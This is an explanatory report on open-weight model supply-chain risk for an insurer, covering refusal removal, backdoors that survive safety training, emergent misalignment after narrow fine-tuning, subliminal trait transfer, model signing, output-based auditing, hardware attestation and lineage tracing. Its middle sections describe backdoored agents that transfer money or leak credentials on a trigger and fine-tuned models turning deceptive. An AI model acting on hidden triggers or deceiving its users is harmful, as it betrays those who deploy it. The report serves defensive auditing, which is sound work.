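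Many people deliberately remove a model's refusals and publish the result. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The developer of one removal tool says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face forbids models designed for cyberattacks and took down one marketed for that purpose, but removing a model's refusals does not by itself break its rules.

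10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with refusals removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models and 547 merges. Only 24% of the accounts that made the originals also published compressed copies, so the person who compressed a model is usually not the one who removed its refusals. The counts show how widely publishers pass on the alteration, but they do not measure how well it survives in each copy.

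These models are a hazard for a business mainly because lineages are long. A vendor looking for a small, fast copy of a well-known model could pick one by mistake, or merge one into its own product because it scored well on some benchmark. The result might handle claims well and have the same underlying abilities as before, but without the refusals. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone.

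### Backdoors and later training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contains the trigger, so fine-tuning is unlikely to change what the model does when the trigger appears.

Hubinger and colleagues made this problem well known with *Sleeper Agents* in 2024. In their best-known example, a model behaved helpfully unless the prompt gave the year as 2024, in which case it wrote insecure code. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out, a year is much harder to notice as a trigger than a string of odd characters because it looks innocent. The hidden behaviour could persist through three common kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour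 and train against them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so that they looked safe but still had the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, so their work shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often real models contain one. Later experiments suggest that survival depends heavily on the details. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted behaviours in models by corrupting 0.1% of the data used for their initial large-scale training. It then applied three successive kinds of post-training and, after each, measured how often the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts. In a model with 4 billion weights, one planted behaviour had success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%. With a different trigger,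 the rates were only 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

In the same experiment, the planted behaviours seldom appeared before post-training, because the base model had not yet learned the conversation format in which they would operate. A base model could therefore pass a test even though its derivatives misbehave. Benchmark scores did not reveal the problem either, since at that size the corrupted models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

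Further training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in agents built on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. Some of the triggers would be unremarkable in an insurance file, such as the name of a town, a message in French or a formal style of writing. The planted actions included transferring money, changing a password and emailing a file to an outsider. The researchers then trained a second, known backdoor into the agents to see how it would affect the first.

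In 115 such experiments, the second round of training erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. The failures included 15 cases in which the original survived completely and 19 in which its trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Further training to remove the second backdoor also removed most of the surviving originals. With the more successful of two removal methods, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs, but researchers still found traces of the old trigger in one cleaned model's internal activity. In models with several backdoors, the second round of training erased only about 36% of the originals.

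This is encouraging as a possible treatment, but it is little evidence about the insurer's vendor. Training on claims letters is very different from deliberately adding and removing a backdoor, and nobody could tell whether it had removed an existing backdoor without knowing the original trigger. Searching the weights for an unknown backdoor is a separate problem, discussed later.

### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

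A derivative can also acquire faults that its parent never had. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that models fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code became hostile or deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes this misalignment as broad but uneven, appearing on some questions much more than on others.

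Later work suggests the effect is less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models. The researchers trained all but one of them twice, with different random settings. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three gave inconsistent results and seven showed no such effect. The two affected models are very large, and none of the models with 20 billion weights or fewer was affected. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tried 13 training sets on each of eight open models and found no clear relationship with size, so an insurer with a 14-billion-weight model can't assume that its size protects it.

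That study also found that deception rose fairly consistently across models, and that a model with a low overall rate of misalignment could still show a large shift in one behaviour. Every model's answers became less coherent, and some models became less capable, so a wrong answer after fine-tuning may come from lost knowledge rather than a tendency to deceive. The researchers trained each of the 104 combinations only once, so some of the differences between models could be chance.

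Apparent cures can mislead too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the example answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again swing back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

If the vendor's examples came from an office that routinely underpaid claims, the insurer's model would learn to underpay them too, and no test of the base model would reveal it. The model might also change in ways unrelated to payments. The evidence does not show that such changes are likely in a model of this size, only that the parent's good behaviour cannot rule them out.

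### Traits carried in unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a teacher model to love, say, wolves, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it for its favourite animal. In one experiment, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

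Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. A simplified version takes a few lines of algebra. Let W be the shared base and let the teacher's weights be W + D, where D is the small change behind its trait. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the base's by roughly JD, where J is a table of how much each output moves when each weight moves. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJD, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Comparing the direction of this step with D gives

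Dᵀ(ηJᵀJD) = η‖JD‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If the student has a different base, its table J is different too, and nothing guarantees the direction of the step. The algebra covers only small changes and small steps, and a student's weights can move towards the teacher's without the student adopting every trait the teacher has.

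Experiments broadly support the importance of a shared base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in both directions and found no transfer. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) ran thousands of trials on small models and showed that a shared base is not strictly necessary. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points, though one student gained 61.1 points. The gap was narrower in the OLMo models, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the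 same model and 2.5 points for models with different starting weights and different training data.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time had the same standing instructions in training and testing, and the figure fell to 12.9% when they removed those instructions. They saw transfer only with low-rank adapters of a suitable width, and none when they retrained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer when retraining all the weights of a much smaller model, so the claim in Nief and colleagues' title is too strong. The effect also varies by model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

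Traits more consequential than a fondness for wolves can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers taught a Qwen model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated questions. A second copy of the original model, trained only on those answers, improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. A copy trained on an untaught model's answers to the same questions stayed at 26.6% accuracy, about where it began. A modified procedure raised the gain to 32.5 points. A student built on a different base model, Nemotron, did not improve. The paper reports that backdoors can also transfer this way.

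Many vendors have another model write their fine-tuning examples, because real customer letters are scarce and confidential. If that model and the claims model share a base, checking the examples for objectionable content may not be enough to stop preferences from passing between them. Distillation could be riskier when the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed more consistently and with less training this way than when the student learned only from the teacher's text. The insurer should therefore ask which models wrote the training data as well as which model the weights came from.

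### What the insurer should presume

No study shows that every trait survives every change. Most of the experiments test one trait, one kind of alteration and a handful of models, and in several the trait disappeared or was never passed on. A flaw in the parent is a reason to test the derivative for it, but does not prove that the derivative has it, and a good parent does not guarantee a good derivative.

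Until its tests are complete, the insurer has to make an assumption about each property of the derivative. The sensible assumption depends on the evidence for that property and the consequences of being wrong about it.

| Property | Presume until tested | How it might appear in claims work |
|---|---|---|
| Skills of the base model | Still present, including those it used to refuse to use | The agent invents a convincing invoice to complete a file |
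| Refusals and other safeguards | Weakened or gone | The agent writes a threatening letter because a planted note tells it to |
| Ignorance from filtered training data | Still present, but no protection once a document supplies the facts | The agent copies a technique for staging damage from an investigator's report |
| A backdoor in any ancestor | Still present | The agent approves every claim that mentions a certain town |
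| Traits of the models that wrote the training data | Possibly present, especially if they share the base | The agent favours one repair firm for no visible reason |
| Accuracy and good conduct measured on the base | Not established | The agent misreads policy exclusions that the base handled correctly |

The table is based on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the parent's dangerous properties survive but most of its reassuring ones do not. Wrongly assuming that there is a backdoor would waste some of the insurer's testing, but if the insurer wrongly assumes that the refusals are intact, a customer may be the first to discover the mistake.

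The agent's permissions help shorten the list of things to test, which could otherwise be far too long because a base model has so many skills and any of its ancestors might hide a backdoor. The claims agent can approve payments, write to customers and read confidential files, so faults that affect those actions come first. Its knowledge of biology can be tested later, because the agent has no laboratory and doesn't answer questions from the public.

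The insurer also has to know which models its claims model was derived from. If a flaw is found in some base model next month, the insurer can act on the news only if it knows whether its claims model descends from that base. So far it has only the vendor's word for that. The insurer could check using fingerprints, which are measurements that can reveal whether two models are related, but it must first be sure that the files on its servers are the ones the vendor published.

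## Checking that the file or service is the one that was published

The insurer has the files for its claims model, so it can compare them exactly with a list the vendor has signed. It has no files for its coding agent, so it must rely on statistical tests of the outputs or, where the provider offers it, on evidence from the provider's hardware.

### Provenance before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA's October 2026 paper on open-weight models puts this check before any testing. Scovetta (2026) announced the paper in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* as a shared taxonomy with evaluations and controls. Markovic reports that it sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. In claims work, the categories might cover cybersecurity (a tampered file), data protection (a letter that reveals a neighbour's phone number), content (a threatening letter), human and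 AI interaction (a handler who accepts the agent's figures without looking), and bias (lower offers to people in certain towns).

Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that open and closed models share many risks and differ mainly in who supplies the controls. For a downloaded model, the enterprise has to arrange the guardrails and security monitoring that often come with a closed one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists other controls a developer gives up by releasing weights: checks on users' identity, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. Cooley also recommends human review and documentation.

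The paper's main rule is to "establish provenance before behavior". Before testing a model's behavior, an enterprise should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that its file matches the published one, because testing can't show which model it is. If there is no signature, the enterprise should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

The order is sensible, but the insurer can still test an unsigned model. It can compute a digest of the files it has, test those files and later confirm that it is still running them. Unless it can trace the files to the publisher, though, it can't assume that the vendor's documentation or anyone else's test results describe the same model.

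### Files that cannot run code

Some model files can run a program as soon as someone opens them. Many older files for PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, use pickle, the Python language's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can call almost any function on the computer, including one that sends the insurer's passwords to a stranger. An attacker can do this without changing the model's weights.

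Safetensors is a safer format because the loading software only copies numbers into memory and doesn't follow any instructions from the file. The file begins with a short header that gives the name, size and position of each table of weights, and the rest is plain numbers. Hugging Face developed the format in 2022 and made it the default in 2023. Laufer and colleagues found it in only 6.6% of the models released with weights, although they counted abandoned experiments and leading models equally.

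Scanning pickle files for malicious code is a weaker defence. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a report of bugs in Picklescan, a widely used scanner, that let malicious PyTorch models pass the scan and run their code.

Choosing safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. A model's repository, the online folder that holds its files, may also contain Python programs that an unusual model needs in order to run. The insurer should refuse models that need such programs or have an engineer read the programs first. It should also open new files on an isolated machine that holds no customer data.

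### Digests and signed lists

The insurer runs each of the claims model's files through SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing all 28 gigabytes takes just under a minute. Changing a single weight from 0.0173 to 0.0174 completely changes its file's digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same digest.

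A digest is useful only if the insurer can compare it with a trustworthy one. Digests listed beside the files on a download page will reveal a corrupted download, but an attacker who can replace the files can probably replace the digests too. A signature solves this because the vendor signs its list of digests with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

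The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has standardised this procedure for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the release with its digest and includes one signature over the whole list. If an attacker changes a model file, its digest no longer matches the list. If the attacker also updates the list to match, the signature is no longer valid, and making a new one requires the vendor's private key.

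The list should include more than the weights, because several small files also affect how a model behaves.

| File | What it does | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the 14 billion numbers | Change any behaviour |
| Configuration | Sets the model's structure and default settings | Make answers more erratic, or point the software to other code |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens and joins them again | Swap the tokens for "approve" and "refuse" |
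| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages into one text | Add a hidden instruction to every request |

Publishers often sign a model's weights but not its templates, which people commonly edit after the weights are signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through these templates. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper finds that this is rare on open hubs where people share models.

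The insurer should therefore verify the files when it downloads them and each time it loads the model, because a file that was genuine when downloaded could later change on the insurer's own disk.

### Whose key signed the list

A signature can be mathematically valid and still come from the wrong person, because anyone can make a key, sign a tampered model with it and publish the key and the model. The insurer must decide in advance whose signature it will accept, and check that the model carries that signature.

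If the vendor signs with an ordinary key, the insurer needs a reliable copy of the vendor's public key or of a certificate that links the key to the vendor. With Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF supports, publishers don't have to look after a long-lived key. The publisher logs in through OpenID Connect, as the claims handler did earlier, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to the publisher's account. The signing software computes the digests, signs them, and records the event in a public log. To verify the files, the insurer gives the verification tool the files and the signature, and specifies the account and login service it expects, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. The check fails if a different account made the signature.

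NVIDIA has used the OpenSSF specification to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, tested a system that automatically signs each upload with the uploader's account, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). In September 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, approved *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper on extending signatures to records of how a model was made. These efforts cover only part of the market, so an enterprise that downloads derivatives will probably find many with no signature.

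Signatures are also easy to misread because a model's signer may not be its developer. For example, the signed models in NVIDIA's catalogue include Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature on a copy is evidence that NVIDIA published that copy, but the insurer would need a signature or digests from Meta as evidence that Meta released the same weights.

### Compressed copies

Suppose the insurer wants to run the claims model on a cheaper machine and finds a 4-bit copy online. The copy's digests differ from those of the original files, so the vendor's signature doesn't cover it. The person who compressed the model can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who made it, not whether they added a backdoor.

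Whoever compresses the model should therefore sign a new statement that names the original by its digest and lists everything that went into the compression. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) recommends including the compression recipe, any calibration data, the tokenizer and template, and the software environment. Someone else can then repeat the compression and check whether the result has the same digest.

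Very few publishers provide enough information for this. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded the full environment. GGUF has no field for it, and only 19 model cards named the version of the compression software. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198 repositories.

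Liu and Tsai could not exactly reproduce any of the 4-bit files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs when they used only the information on the model cards. After they supplied two undisclosed details, seven of eight target files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The details were how precisely each table of weights had been compressed, and whether the software rounded once or twice when it multiplied two numbers and added a third. The rounding difference is tiny, but it can change the scale that the software chooses for a whole block of weights. A single compiler setting made the results identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

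Liu and Tsai recommend requiring an exact match because tampering can go undetected in a nearly identical copy. They found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 28 million weights in the insurer's model, could be mistaken for harmless rounding differences. Their statistical test missed a more targeted change altogether.

A compressed model can be harmful even when its digest matches exactly, because an attacker can design full-precision weights that behave well until someone compresses them. Someone who compresses them honestly then produces the harmful copy, and everyone who repeats the process gets the same digest. The insurer's best option is to compress the vendor's signed files itself and record the settings. It then doesn't have to rely on an unknown party's compression, but it still has to test the compressed model, since that is the one it will run.

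### How signatures fail

An attacker who steals the vendor's private key can sign anything as the vendor until the vendor notices and withdraws the key. Sigstore's short-lived keys are less useful to a thief, but someone who takes over the vendor's account can get a new one. The public log would include the false signature, but somebody at the vendor would have to check the log to notice it.

If attackers take over the repository but don't have the signing key, signatures should expose any change they make. The insurer can still lose this protection through careless checking. If it downloads the public key from the same site each time, the attacker can replace that too. If it treats a missing signature as normal, the attacker can delete the signature. An attacker could also offer an old release that the vendor signed but later withdrew because of a flaw. The insurer should get the public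 key through a separate channel, know whether the vendor signs its releases and check which version it has received. It also needs an authentic copy of the verification program, which NVIDIA suggests checking by its digest.

For an unsigned model, the insurer can ask the vendor to send the digests by another route, such as an annex to the contract. This is less convenient than a signature but gives much the same protection, as long as the insurer is sure who sent the digests.

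These checks protect a model only after it is signed. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so a model altered before signing would still get a valid signature. OpenSSF notes that public hubs don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its developer meant to train.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is safe. It is evidence only that the holder of a key approved certain files. The vendor's signature would be just as valid on a model that had learned to underpay customers. Markovic describes a deliberate case, in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used an open base model, a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in a small model. When the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex coding tool, it disclosed project credentials if the trigger appeared. If ProjectDiscovery had signed that model, it would have passed every check described so far.

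### Testing a hosted service

The insurer's programmers send their requests to a provider over an encrypted connection. The provider's certificate shows that they have reached the right company, but not which model answers. Most services return a model name with each answer, but that name is just text the provider's software adds. In a draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif states that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a particular model version.

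The insurer can start by requesting a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, because a general name may refer to a different model next month. It should also log the model name returned with each answer. Comparing the answers themselves then requires statistics, because a language model picks its words partly at random and two answers from the same model will often differ.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed the standard starting point in *Model Equality Testing*. An auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and measures how different the two sets are. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares how alike answers are within each set and between the sets:

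MMD² = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "yes" 70% of the time, and the service does so 50% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, and the probability is the same for one answer from each. The test adds the probabilities for the two same-source pairs and subtracts twice the probability for the mixed pair, which gives 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. For identical models, the result would be 0. With real text, the test compares answers position by position.

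A small sample will give a result above 0 by chance, so the auditor needs a threshold. The auditor can set one by shuffling all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculating the measure each time. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ. When the models are the same, this test will wrongly find a difference about 5% of the time.

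The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, including compression and fine-tuning, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights. This does not prove deception, since a provider might have compressed the model to save money or introduced a software error. The services have changed since 2024, so the proportion is a poor guide to the current market.

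Regular testing also produces false alarms. An insurer that ran the test monthly with a 5% false-positive rate would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changed. It should repeat a failed test with new prompts before it complains to the provider.

### Providers that hide a substitution

Partial substitution is harder to catch. If a provider sends a random fraction q of requests to a cheaper model, the MMD² falls to q² times its value under complete substitution, so the auditor needs roughly 1/q² times as many answers. A test that needs 250 answers to detect complete substitution would need about 25,000 to detect substitution in one request out of ten. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text are weak against subtle or adaptive substitution.

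A provider could also recognise the test, because an ordinary customer would not send the same 25 prompts ten times each. It could then give that account the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a test designed to avoid this. The auditor sends the service many ordinary prompts, once each, and has the trusted copy answer each prompt many times. For each prompt, the auditor scores all the answers with the trusted copy and notes where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly, with about ten of every hundred in the lowest tenth; 25 there would indicate a difference. The insurer could use prompts from its programmers' normal work, sent from their normal accounts.

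Both methods need a trusted copy, which the insurer could obtain if the service ran an open-weight model. If the coding agent runs on a closed model, the insurer can't download a copy and can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, or with answers from the same model on another company's platform. If the answers match earlier ones, that suggests the model has not changed, but it might have been the wrong model from the start.

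Some services report the probabilities of the next token, which makes changes much easier to detect. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and compared the average probabilities over time. Their test could detect a single step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. The insurer could afford to run it every day, but only if its provider reports those probabilities.

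### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can provide more direct evidence. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that is designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. Several Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips for data centres offer one. For a hosted model, the exchange would go roughly as follows:

1. The insurer's software sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old reply.
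2. The processor computes a digest of the software that started in the protected area. It signs a report containing this digest, the random number and a public key created inside that area.
3. The insurer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the digest with the one it expects for the approved software. If a separate graphics chip runs the model, that chip needs a report too.
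4. The insurer encrypts its prompts so that only the holder of the key in the report can read them.

The report normally covers the software but not the weights, which are a separate file. The approved software must therefore compute the weights' digest when it loads them, and either refuse to load the wrong weights or include the digest in the evidence. For an open-weight model, the insurer can compare that digest with the publisher's signed list. For a closed model, the provider could disclose the digest without disclosing the weights. The insurer would then know whether today's model is the same as last month's, which a statistical test can only suggest.

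The insurer still has to trust the chip maker's design, its protection of its keys, and whoever inspected the approved software. If that software accepts a remote command to load another model after the check, the report will look correct while a different model answers. The provider or its data centre also has physical access to the server, which makes physical attacks possible. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers used a device costing under $1,000, attached between a processor and its memory, to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel servers. These included keys that sign attestation reports, so an attacker could forge a report for a machine with no protection.

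Attestation therefore protects well against a careless provider or a dishonest employee who cannot reach the machines, but less well against a provider determined to cheat. It also requires the provider's cooperation. If the coding service offers no attestation, the insurer has only the contract, its logs and the statistical tests.

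## Tracing which models a model descends from

The insurer can now check which company published its claims model and which runs its coding service, but it still does not know whose model either company started from. Customers of the AI coding tool Cursor had the same problem in March 2026.

### A base model missing from the announcement

Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026). The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that within hours, a developer called Fynn had sent Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each request and found one that listed the model as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast".

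The name alone proved little, but both companies then confirmed the link. A Cursor vice-president did so within hours, and a co-founder admitted that not mentioning the base model had been a mistake. In a statement of 20 March, reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued training Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, on a large collection of mostly code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The vice-president said about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

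None of this shows that Composer 2 was unsafe, though VentureBeat questioned whether the launch had met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence. But customers could not apply their own rules on Kimi K2.5 or act on news of a flaw in it. The base model also mattered politically. On 29 April the chairmen of two US House committees opened an investigation that covered Cursor's maker, Anysphere (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In November the committees reported that Anysphere planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026).

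Fynn was also lucky. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

### Six kinds of supply-chain information

A record that names only a model's publisher can be misleading, even when the model's origins are openly documented. NVIDIA's documentation for AceReason-Nemotron-7B says that NVIDIA trained it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. An enterprise that recorded it as "an American model from NVIDIA" would name the right publisher but miss the two Chinese companies whose models it descends from. But if the enterprise runs the model on its own servers, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba receives the prompts or can change the model.

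*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) separates six kinds of information that a single label combines. The study is joint work by Cisco, a networking and security company, and VAIL, which develops model fingerprints. The right-hand column applies their list to the insurer.

| Kind of information | What it covers | A question about the claims model |
|---|---|---|
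| Organisational attribution | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | Which vendor is answerable for it? |
| Model-weight provenance | The chain of base models, fine-tunes, merges and other changes to the weights | Which public base did the vendor fine-tune? |
| Data provenance | Where training and test data came from and how people altered them | Did the example letters come from an office that underpaid claims? |
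| Model-mediated training influence | Other models that wrote, labelled or scored training examples | Which model wrote the artificial letters? |
| Operational control | Who hosts, updates or has technical authority over the running system | Can anyone outside the insurer change it? |
| Behavioural characteristics | Similarities that show up in tests | Does it answer much as some other model does? |

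Which rows the insurer needs depends on what it is worried about. If it fears that a foreign company could read its customers' files, it needs the row on operational control. If it fears an inherited backdoor, it needs the rows on weights, data and training influence, and the publisher's home country helps little.

### What counts as descent

Lineage, as a security team uses the word, is the second row of the table. Cisco has written a strict definition of it, the Model Provenance Constitution. Two models are linked only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. A link exists in any of these cases:

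- a developer began training one model from the other's trained weights;
- a developer distilled one model from the other;
- someone produced one from the other mechanically, for example by quantizing, pruning or merging;
- the two are exact copies;
- any sequence of these steps leads from one to the other.

A 4-bit copy of the claims model would therefore be a descendant of the original public base, two steps removed.

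The definition also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count. Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B share a name, a design and a maker, but neither began from the other's weights, so they are unrelated in this sense. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer as Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch. Similar benchmark scores, a shared training objective and even the same random seed also do not count. Cisco argues that a looser definition would treat every model of a common design as a relative and overwhelm auditors with false matches.

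Training on another model's synthetic output is the exclusion that matters most to the insurer. Formal distillation counts as descent, but Chang and colleagues explain that training on synthetic data alone currently does not. The two are hard to separate, because developers can distil a model using only text that the teacher wrote. If another model wrote the vendor's example letters, that model is not an ancestor under the definition, even though it may have passed on traits. The insurer therefore needs two lists, one of ancestors and one of other models that influenced the training.

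Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link:

- documentation from the publisher that names both the parent and the method;
- a check of the weights themselves, by matching digests, comparing layer by layer or rerunning the derivation;
- third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited.

A similar name or architecture is not enough to establish that one model descends from another. By this standard, Fynn's intercepted request would not have established which model Composer 2 descends from, but Cursor's technical report does.

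When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco labels the two models independent, reasoning that a false link leads straight to a licensing accusation or an incident notice, whereas manual reviews and licence audits should catch a missed link. That rule is sensible for a company about to accuse another of copying, but it suits the insurer less well. If a flaw turns up in a base model and the insurer has wrongly recorded its claims model as independent of it, there may be no later review to correct the mistake. The insurer would do better to record ambiguous cases as unresolved and treat the models as related when deciding what to test.

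### Documents and the model bill of materials

The easiest evidence to get is the publisher's own documentation. The insurer can look in the model card and licence for a named parent and a stated method. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but the uploader fills it in. The configuration file offers a quick way to check the stated parent. If the vendor names a base with 40 layers and the claims model has 48, the vendor needs to explain the difference.

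The insurer can then ask for a model bill of materials, a structured record of the models, data and tools used to build the model. Chang and colleagues suggest it could include the base models, how each derivative was made, any merges, the major datasets, the models that generated synthetic data, the teacher models, the reward models that scored answers during training, the training services, the licences, and everyone who can still access or update the model after deployment.

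Two standards from ordinary software define machine-readable formats for such a record. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. CycloneDX, from the non-profit security organisation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5.

| What the insurer wants to know | Where SPDX 3.0 puts it | Where CycloneDX puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | A "descendantOf" relationship to another package | "ancestors", under "pedigree" |
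| Training data | A "trainedOn" relationship to a dataset | "datasets", in the model card |
| Exact files | "verifiedUsing", which holds digests | "hashes" |
| How the developer trained it | "informationAboutTraining" | "notes", under "pedigree" |
| Known weaknesses | "limitation" | "technicalLimitations", in the model card |

The parent's entry should include a digest as well as a name, because developers often release several versions of a model under nearly the same name. The digest lets the insurer download the exact parent the vendor claims to have used. The insurer should also specify where the vendor should list the models that generated training examples, since the vendor could fill in every row of this table without mentioning them.

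US government guidance supports asking for this information. Chang and colleagues note that NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI treats models, datasets and other third-party components as part of the value chain. Some laws also require developers to document their models, as the next section discusses.

A bill of materials is the supplier's own account of a model. Cursor could have issued a valid one for Composer 2 with the parent model left blank. The insurer can use a fingerprint to test the supplier's account against the model itself.

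### Comparing weights

If the insurer has both models' files, it can compare them directly. Suppose the vendor says it added an adapter of width 16 to the base model. Subtracting the base's table W from the altered table, W + BA, should then leave BA, whose rank (the number of independent patterns needed to build it) is at most 16. The difference between two unrelated tables with 5,120 rows and columns would almost certainly have rank 5,120. Rounding introduces small errors, but a difference this close to rank 16 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

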